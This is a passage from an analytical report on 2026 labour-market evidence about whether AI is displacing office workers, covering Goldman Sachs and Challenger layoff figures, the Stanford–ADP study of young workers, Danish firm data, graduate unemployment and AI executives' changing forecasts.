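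The other weakness is that displaced workers don't necessarily become unemployed. If a dismissed paralegal takes a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, that other person may end up unemployed instead. AI has then raised unemployment in the unexposed group, so the comparison understates its effect or even makes it look negative.

Researchers can track workers more easily in Denmark, where official records follow individuals when they change jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined these records with a survey that asked workers in 11 occupations about AI, so they could study people who used it instead of relying on a score for the whole occupation. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that their 2025 study found no significant effect on earnings or hours, though productivity increased. Danish employers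 can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law doesn't explain the result. But the study covers an earlier generation of AI, mostly chatbots that helped people with their work, so it can't show what agents did in 2026.

American studies from the same period disagree. *The (Short-Term) Effects* found that earnings rose in more exposed US occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. It also cites Dominski and Lee, who matched changing exposure scores to the Current Population Survey and found that higher exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. When researchers can get both results from the same survey, the effect is probably small enough that the result depends on how they measure exposure.

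### Where Goldman Sachs finds an effect

Economists at Goldman Sachs do see signs of job losses. The investment bank doesn't develop AI, but it does business with companies that do. In its 1 December tracker, higher AI adoption had a statistically significant association with weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and with higher unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the bank sees a drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

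The evidence seems to have strengthened during the year. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman considered the effects visible but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, a Goldman memo described them as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Sarah Dong, one of the tracker's two authors, wrote that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

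Technology companies adopted AI early, but they had also hired too many people during the pandemic, so a correlation across industries doesn't prove that AI caused the weakness. The list of occupations is more convincing, because graphic designers and customer service representatives work in many industries that had no such hiring boom.

Goldman's result and Yale's can both be right, because the effect Goldman estimates is much smaller than what Yale's researchers designed their method to detect. As of June, Goldman's model put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Over 18 months, that would total about 198,000 jobs, or roughly one in every 800 in the country.

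### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

News reports about AI and jobs usually rely on a more direct measure, the number of layoffs for which companies cite AI as a reason. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month the firm, which doesn't sell AI, adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the employer's stated reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

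This method puts a cut in the AI category when an employer cites AI, without requiring evidence that AI now does the work. It also counts planned cuts rather than people who have left. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Many of those workers will still be employed when the forecast's 18 months end, and most probably aren't office workers, since they make and ship goods.

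Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November for all reasons, 71% more than in October. A Chinese summary of the report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), lists 20,992 AI-related cuts in November, 142,393 so far this year and 214,218 since 2023. This year's AI total is 160% higher than in the same months of 2025.

AI's *share* of announced cuts has grown even faster, from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% this year, but this exaggerates the change. Total announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, and more than half of that fall was in government, where cuts had been extremely high in 2025. With fewer government layoffs in the total, AI's share would have risen even if companies had cited it no more often than before.

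Monthly counts of AI-related job cuts vary widely. Lichtenberg's article on Goldman's tracker reports a record 38,579 in May and only 1,265 in October. November's total was more than 16 times October's. These swings mostly reflect when a few large companies announced cuts, rather than changes in AI's ability to do office work. Procter & Gamble's plan may account for much of the latest increase, since the company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later.

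The change in which companies cite AI for layoffs could matter more than the total. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026), reprinted from The Hill, quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. Insurers employ many people to read documents and enter data, so if the forecast comes true at all, it should come true early at companies like these.

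Goldman keeps its own count. It found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000, so the two agree fairly well. Over 42 months, Goldman's figure comes to

208,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 5,000 a month

The official measure of layoffs is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. In 2024 and 2025 it typically recorded around 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month, because people routinely lose jobs when shops close, projects end or managers dismiss them.

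| Measure | Jobs per month |
| --- | --- |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman) | 5,000 |
| Modeled net drag from AI, as of June 2026 (Goldman) | 11,000 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, January to November 2026 (Challenger) | 13,000 |
| All announced cuts, January to November 2026 (Challenger) | 63,000 |
| All layoffs and discharges, typical of 2024 and 2025 (official survey) | about 1,700,000 |
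| Half of all office jobs lost over 18 months (calculated above) | about 1,800,000 |

The layoffs Goldman counted are about 0.3% of all layoffs in a typical month. Challenger's higher average for this year is still less than 1%. If the forecast as the headlines described it were coming true through layoffs, the official number of layoffs would roughly double, and the increase would be noticeable even if companies gave no reason for the cuts.

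Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. This does not offset the 208,000 layoffs, contrary to what some articles imply, because the construction figure is an estimate of jobs above a trend and the layoff figure is a sum of announcements. A laid-off copywriter is also unlikely to become an electrician. The building boom helps explain how total employment could hold up while AI reduced some kinds of office work, but the construction jobs last only until the buildings are finished.

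### Why the stated reason may be wrong

Companies have reasons to blame layoffs on AI whether or not AI caused them. Martha Gimbel, executive director of the Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that a chief executive would rather talk about preparing the company for a changing world than admit to mismanaging it. Oxford Economics, a research firm, suspected that some companies had hired too many people and were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Critics call blaming AI for such layoffs "AI washing".

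A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. If a company dismisses 1,000 people who each cost $150,000 a year, it frees $150 million a year for chips and data centers. It can honestly attribute the layoffs to AI even though no AI system does any of their work, so these layoffs aren't evidence that AI can automate office tasks.

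One way to check a company's claim that AI caused layoffs is to see whether it names the work AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labor-data company Lightcast both say a layoff plan should name that work. The claim is believable if, for example, an insurer closes a claims-entry team after installing software that reads claims forms, but an announcement about "becoming an AI-first company" is too vague to show whether AI has replaced any work.

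The counts may also be too low, because they include only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI. If an accounting firm loses six juniors a year to other jobs and stops replacing them because AI prepares the first drafts, it will have 12 fewer accountants after two years without announcing a layoff. The counts also miss vacancies that managers decide not to advertise, and most layoffs at small firms, which rarely announce them for any reason.

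Some companies may also avoid mentioning AI because they fear the publicity. In January Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts and attributed them to reducing bureaucracy. Yale's data, which Rogelberg treats as support for that explanation, describe the national labor market and can't show why one company cut jobs. Amazon would also have had good reason to give this explanation even if AI had played a part.

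It is impossible to tell whether these errors cancel out. Goldman's model puts the drag at 11,000 jobs a month, more than double the average of 5,000 layoffs Goldman counted. That gap would make sense if hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies reduce employment more than dismissals do. But the two figures cover different periods, and this year's counts of announced cuts are close to the modeled number. The total would have to be off by a factor of more than 100 to come near what the headlines claim.

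The current numbers could all look reassuring because of their timing. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and that Goldman expects the same with AI. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman forecasts another year of a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which employers neither recruit nor dismiss many people. If that is right, Suleyman's 18-month window will close before the layoffs arrive. A recession in early 2027 could quickly bring them forward, but it would also make AI's effect much harder to separate from other causes.

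### How large an effect the data could miss

Beech, in her August brief on federal statistics, concluded that they can't yet show conclusively whether and how AI is changing the labor market. The information exists, but in separate collections that researchers can't easily combine:

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly employment by occupation | Enough respondents to follow a single occupation closely |
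| Monthly payroll survey | Employment and pay by industry | Occupations |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly hires, openings and layoffs | Occupations; it samples only about 16,000 workplaces |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly figures | Everyone who doesn't file, including most contractors |
| Linked employer–employee records | The same worker followed from job to job | Occupations; results arrive four to six months late |
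| Legally required notices of mass layoffs | Advance warning from larger employers | Remote workers and small firms; employers don't send them to the federal government |

The linked records come closest to the data needed to test reading C, because they could show what happened to each dismissed worker. But they don't include occupations, so researchers can't use them to tell a bank's programmers from its security guards. Some states have started to add job titles.

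Beech doesn't put a number on the effect that could escape notice, but the sampling errors give a fair idea. A monthly change in the unemployment rate has to be about 0.2 percentage points before it is clearly more than chance. In a labor force of 170 million, that is

170,000,000 × 0.002 = 340,000 people

If AI put 300,000 people out of work in a month, the unemployment rate alone might therefore not show it. That is more than all the layoffs Goldman has attributed to AI in three and a half years. The rise in unemployment would be even harder to identify if it were spread over a longer period, because interest rates, immigration and retirement also move the rate.

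For one profession, the blind spot is proportionally much larger. An occupation with 1% of all workers might have 500 respondents in the monthly survey. The typical random error in its size is then about 1 ÷ √500, or 4.5%, and the margin for comparing two separate months, at 90% confidence, is

1.645 × √2 × 4.5% ≈ 10%

Such an occupation could lose a tenth of its jobs, about 160,000, and a comparison of February 2026 with February 2027 might not clearly show the loss. This calculation is simplified because it leaves out how the real survey chooses households. The survey interviews many of the same households a year apart, which reduces the error, and samples them in clusters, which increases it.

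State records may fill part of the gap sooner, since unemployment insurance claims arrive weekly. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses these claims to follow AI-related trends in job loss. It is an independent project, run with California's employment department, in the state where many AI companies are based. But Beech notes that in some years most unemployed Americans didn't apply for benefits, and a graduate who never got hired usually can't claim them.

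The government also surveys people who have lost their jobs, in a supplement to the Current Population Survey that runs every other January. The next one is due in January 2028, five months after the forecast's 18-month window closes.

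## Young workers in exposed occupations

Layoff counts don't include cuts in hiring. If those cuts mostly affect beginners, they barely change national employment figures, because beginners make up a small share of the workforce. The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The title refers to young workers, who may feel AI's effects first.

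### The payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that employ over 26 million people. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. The records contain age and job title, so the researchers could follow 22-year-old customer service representatives separately from 45-year-old ones, which the Current Population Survey is too small to allow. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same person's records in other months.

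The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, based on what language models could do, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are in one of the two least exposed. They then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

None of the three researchers works for an AI developer, but they have commercial ties. ADP helps fund their Stanford lab and can review the paper to protect confidential information. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses measure AI. Neither tie gives them an obvious reason to find job losses, though both companies gain from interest in the subject.

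### What the 19% gap measures

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three it grew by about 10%. If both started at 100, the exposed occupations now employ 89 young people and the less exposed ones 110:

gap = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

The 19% is therefore a shortfall relative to where young workers' employment in exposed occupations would have been if it had kept pace. Their employment actually fell by 11%, and the study doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

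Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The contrast between younger and older workers is the best argument that something unusual is happening to beginners, because an ordinary slump in banking or software would probably have hurt their older colleagues too.

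Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from a difference in hiring rates that opened up after 2022. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect.

A small cut in hiring is enough to reduce the number of young workers at a firm. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 turn 26 and another 15 quit, so the firm needs 40 young recruits a year to stay at 100. If it hires 35 a year instead, and people keep leaving at the same rate, it will have 95 young employees after one year, 92 after two and about 90 after three.

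Employment also varied with the type of AI use. The researchers combined the payroll data with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, and entered automation, augmentation and total use into one regression. Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. The figure shrank steadily with age, to less than 1% for workers over 50. Augmentation had no significant association with young workers' employment. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior work, although Anthropic's labels can't show whether somebody checked the AI's output afterward.

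### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a series

The first version of the study reported a 13% decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this to 16% in November 2025 and to 19% in August 2026. Because they changed the method, the figures can't be read as a steady rise of three points each time.

| Version | Data through | Headline figure | Method | Simple gap on the same data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
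| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression that adjusts for each firm's overall changes | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression that adjusts for each firm's overall changes | Not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison, no adjustment | 19% |

The regression compares jobs within the same firm. Suppose an insurer with many young claims clerks is losing customers and cuts hiring in every department. The simple comparison could count the resulting drop in young clerks as part of the exposure gap. The regression avoids this by removing whatever affects all of the firm's jobs equally.

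By the simple measure the gap grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months, or four points, not six. The regression has moved the other way for the most exposed occupations. In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran it on the new data with the original rules for which firms to include. Results are in log points, each of which is roughly 1%:

| Occupations, ages 22–25 | First release | Same rules, new data | Looser rules, new data |
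| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 | −5.3 (not significant) | −6.8 |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 | −11.3 |

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute the sensitivity to improvements in how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. The estimated effect is now smaller where exposure is highest, which somewhat weakens the AI explanation. In their 2026 summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledge that it raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused. The 19% figure is easier to understand than the earlier ones, but it does less to rule out other explanations.

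### The monthly dashboard

Stanford and ADP launched the dashboard in June and now publish updates every month. At the launch, the summary of Lichtenberg's (2026) article *'It's not going away'* described the finding as AI "eating entry-level work". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab more cautiously says that the dashboard measures a correlation.

Its first research note, with data through April, put the change for workers aged 22 to 25 at −3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and +2.0% in the least exposed, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported. The latest version, updated on 21 October, gives separate figures for women and men:

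| Ages 22–25 | Yearly average since November 2022 | Past year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is falling faster than before, but employment in the least exposed occupations has weakened too, so the gap between them is growing more slowly. For young women, the gap has grown by an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022, but by 1.8 points in the past year. For young men, the figures are 5.2 and 4.2 points. This looks more like a generally bad year for young job seekers than an acceleration in AI's effect. However, the least exposed fifth of occupations had only 6.4% of the sample's jobs in 2022, so its figures for young women may be noisy.

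Among workers aged 22 to 25, about 44% of women were in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference between the sexes to this gap.

### Other possible causes

Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Dropping computer occupations also barely changes it, so overhiring by technology companies can't account for the whole gap.

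Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, employers would hire fewer of them, and hiring would fall most in exposed occupations. For these checks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths, using firms they could follow back to 2018. The gap was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

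The 9-point figure may be too low. AI may be best at replacing the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. They also found a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Poorly prepared graduates can't explain this gap, which extended to workers up to age 30.

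The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release. The end of the boom should not have pushed employment below its earlier level, so the later decline needs another cause, but employment was already falling when ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a February 2026 update in which, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Causes other than AI probably explain the earlier part of the decline.

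The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. In the OPB radio report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. This makes sense if beginners learn much of their job from the colleagues around them, because employers with remote staff would then prefer experienced workers.

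Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring disappeared once their model included remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated that model as closely as they could with ADP's records, and found instead that AI's effect grew and remote work's negative effect disappeared. The results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson's team identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. Brynjolfsson's team also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work may well have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

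### How well the ADP sample represents the country

The sample contains too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations. To see how much this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. They could do so only for 2022 to 2024:

| Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | ADP sample | American Community Survey |
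| --- | --- | --- |
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points (−6 to +1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points (−35 to −7) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points (+10 to +39) |

Across the whole economy, the gap in the survey is about a sixth the size of the gap in the payroll data, and the true figure could be zero. This is the strongest reason not to apply the 19% to all young Americans. In 2024, the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey's responses, which may explain part of the mismatch in education and health.

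But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which include law firms, accounting firms, advertising agencies and software companies. If Suleyman's forecast comes true, it should do so first in these industries. The survey's margin of error for these industries is wide, but the gap is clearly above zero.

### Firms that are known to use AI

ADP removes firms' names from the records, so the Stanford researchers can't tell whether the firms that stopped hiring young people are the ones that use AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a September paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) could identify which firms used AI because they combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. For each firm that first used AI in 2023, they measured how far employment deviated from the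 firm's earlier trend, then compared these deviations with those of firms that hadn't adopted AI.

Adopters had fallen behind by 6% after two years and by 11% in late 2025. They hired less instead of laying workers off, as in the United States, and wages didn't respond. In the adopting firms, AI-exposed occupations were 25% below trend, compared with 7% for other occupations. All of the shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which together employ too few people to affect the national total.

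This is probably better evidence that AI reduces hiring than anything in the payroll study, although it covers workers of all ages. It isn't conclusive, because firms that planned to stay small may have been more likely to try AI. However, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, another Danish study, which Humlum and Vestergaard updated this year, found the same age pattern but no difference between firms that encouraged employees to use AI and firms that hadn't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), by contrast, found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI while senior employment hardly changed.

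### Graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026

If exposed occupations are hiring fewer beginners, more graduates should be out of work. Fairlie and Wu, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this with the Current Population Survey. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer in school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's.

They concentrated on June, July and August, when a new class starts looking for work. In earlier years, graduates' unemployment was almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Comparing June 2026 with March 2026 would show a rise even if AI had no effect, so they used the four previous summers as the baseline. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to be visible.

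They used difference-in-differences to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Across occupations, they found some link between unemployment and the availability of remote work, which fits Deming's explanation better than Brynjolfsson's.

Fairlie and Wu also widened the definition of unemployment to include people who want a job but aren't looking for one, such as a graduate who has moved back home and hasn't sent any applications. They call these people the "sidelined unemployed". Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate of recent graduates, so the official figure misses a good deal of hardship. But the wider rate didn't rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

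Studies disagree on whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers. The strongest 2026 study that finds an effect is probably by Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, because it uses government records instead of data from one payroll company's clients. Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in each state's more exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of these trends may have started earlier. Tucker also had to compare industries instead of occupations, so the study can't distinguish a law firm's associates from its receptionists.

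Frank and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against AI as the cause. They found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed, and AI can't have caused a decline that began before companies had it. But their findings don't rule out an effect since then, and the Stanford team measured a later fall below the pre-pandemic level.

### How both findings can hold

TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) contrasted Fairlie and Wu's result with the Stanford study. The Stanford team counted jobs in certain occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted people without any job, so the two results conflict much less than they seem to.

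The Stanford figures show how far apart these can be. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, and 43 were in the others. By June 2026:

| Occupations | November 2022 | Change | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | −11% | 51 |
| Other three groups | 43 | +10% | 47 |
| All | 100 | −2% | 98 |

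Growth elsewhere made up for most of the loss. Young people's total employment fell by only 2%, even though the gap between the two kinds of occupation was 19%, and a fall that small over three and a half years would hardly change the unemployment rate.

The people involved may still be worse off, for example if a graduate who wanted to be an analyst now works in a shop. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) looks for this by ranking college majors, rather than occupations, by AI exposure. It averages the exposure of the jobs that each major's recent graduates took before AI spread, so a graduate of an exposed major still counts as exposed after taking a job in a shop.

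According to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates of the most exposed majors, and initial earnings fell by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This is some of the best evidence that entry-level workers are worse off, and it comes from a government agency with no commercial interest in AI.

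The 5-point fall in employment seems harder to square with normal unemployment, but it applies only to the most exposed majors. If they produced a fifth of all graduates, the fall would be one point for graduates as a whole. The Current Population Survey could easily miss that. Suppose it reached 1,000 recent graduates in the labor force each summer and 7% were unemployed. The margin of error for a comparison of two summers, at 90% confidence, would be

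1.645 × √2 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

These numbers are made up, and Fairlie and Wu gained some precision by using four earlier summers. Still, "no significant rise" is consistent with a rise of about a point.

Their comparison groups may also hide part of an effect. The Stanford team found that beginners were losing ground in exposed jobs that don't require degrees, so AI may have hurt young people without degrees too. Graduates who can't find office work also compete with them for other jobs. Either way, unemployment would rise in both groups and the difference between them would stay small. *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. It takes the shared rise as a sign that AI isn't responsible, since graduates are much more exposed. That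 is reasonable, and a general hiring slowdown is the simplest explanation, but competition for the same jobs could produce the same pattern.

The difference in timing further reduces the conflict between the two findings. Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in 2026, but four-fifths of the Stanford gap already existed in July 2025. If AI had gradually made things worse for young workers since 2023, the earlier summers in Fairlie and Wu's comparison would already include some of that effect.

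The combined evidence makes it likely that young people find it harder to start a career in exposed occupations than they did in 2022, at least in office-based industries. AI plausibly causes some of this difficulty, but nobody has shown that it causes most of it or that it has left an unusual number of graduates without any work.

### What this means for the forecast

Hiring figures are only weak evidence for reading A, that AI can perform most professional tasks. Employers who can get a first draft from AI have less need for junior staff, and the losses are largest where people use AI to automate tasks. But firms might also stop hiring because they *expect* AI to do the work soon.

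The evidence on older workers matters more for Reading B, which requires AI to do most tasks with no person involved. If AI had taken over most of the work in exposed occupations, employers would probably not have 10% more people aged 35 to 49 doing it, unless demand had more than doubled. More likely, AI now does some of the tasks that firms used to give to beginners, and experienced staff direct and check its work. That would be augmentation for the senior employees, but it would also leave some beginners without a first job, which undermines Suleyman's reassurance in June that his forecast concerned tasks and not jobs.

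For reading C, that the jobs disappear, the Stanford gap is the best evidence so far of any loss, but a generous estimate of its size is still small. Exposed occupations would need to employ about 12 more people for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 to close the gap (0.57 × 21 points). That age group had 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample, so the shortfall equals

0.12 × 0.074 ≈ 0.9%

of all jobs, even if AI caused the whole of it and the ADP firms were typical of the country. If the gap keeps widening at its recent pace of four points in 11 months, it will reach about 24% in August 2027. Even in the age group that has lost the most, three-quarters of the expected jobs would still be there when the forecast falls due.

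## Why capable AI has not yet displaced office workers

Some entry-level workers may have lost opportunities to AI, but most office workers have kept their jobs while the models became far more capable. Several people who build those models expected more disruption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Mousicos reported that Altman told an interviewer his "intuitions were just off".

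### How the forecasts changed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg traced his statements up to June, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported the latest one.

| Date | Amodei's position |
| --- | --- |
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
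| January 2026 | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass |
| May 2026 | If AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time |
| June 2026 | Large and lasting job losses may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |
| November 2026 | AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years |

The May and June statements can be reconciled. People can move into the last 10% of a job only while AI can't do it, so the hopeful version holds as long as AI can't do some part of the work. The dates are harder to reconcile. His first range ended in May 2030, while five years from November 2026 ends in November 2031, so the outer limit of his forecast has moved 18 months later in the 18 months since he made it.

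AI executives were talking more about shared benefits in 2026 because their companies were preparing to go public, according to a Business Insider explanation cited in IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report. That may explain part of Altman's shift to a more cheerful tone, and perhaps Amodei's in May. It doesn't explain Amodei's June essay, which proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that keep staff and, if demand for human labor fell permanently, a basic income paid for partly by taxing companies like his.

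Although executives overestimated the disruption, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders mostly expected progress slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

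Todd was more bullish than most, but he still underestimated AI's progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

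"Almost everyone" is a little strong. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a separate survey of forecasts about 2025 and found that the median forecast was basically right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It clearly underestimated progress only on Cybench, by 20 percentage points.

Forecasters who expected slower change, however, were largely right about jobs. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Economists and AI researchers have offered several explanations for why capable AI has not yet had such an effect.

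### Gaps in what AI can do

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, thinks people remain necessary because AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. One sign of this, he wrote in his July essay on unemployment, is that Claude covers no occupation completely.

McCrory's better evidence concerns expertise. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a note on his essay, reports that people who know a field well succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. People also get better results after six months of using it. McCrory argues that neither expertise nor practice would make this difference if the AI were good enough on its own.

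Those records belong to Anthropic, but independent research points to the same conclusion. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's SIEPR, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, while the more skilled ones picked out the suggestions that did.

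The argument explains why no occupation has disappeared, since none is completely covered, but an occupation can lose most of its jobs without disappearing. A heavily automated firm could cut most of its accountants and still need the few who remain.

Limited ability can't be the only obstacle, because people don't use AI for much of what it can already do. In its March study of AI and the labor market, Anthropic estimated that 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations were theoretically within AI's reach, while actual use of Claude covered 33%. Part of the gap arises because the 33% excludes use of other companies' products, and AI may still need supervision on tasks within its reach. Even so, the gap is wide for the occupations that adopted AI earliest.

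Being needed does not guarantee workers good pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI changes the value of expertise rather than simply removing jobs. Pay should rise where AI leaves the expert tasks to people and fall where AI does those tasks.

### Slow organizations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on the technology. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The essay announced their new nonprofit, which will study such bottlenecks.

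Narayanan and Kapoor first set out the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is minor.

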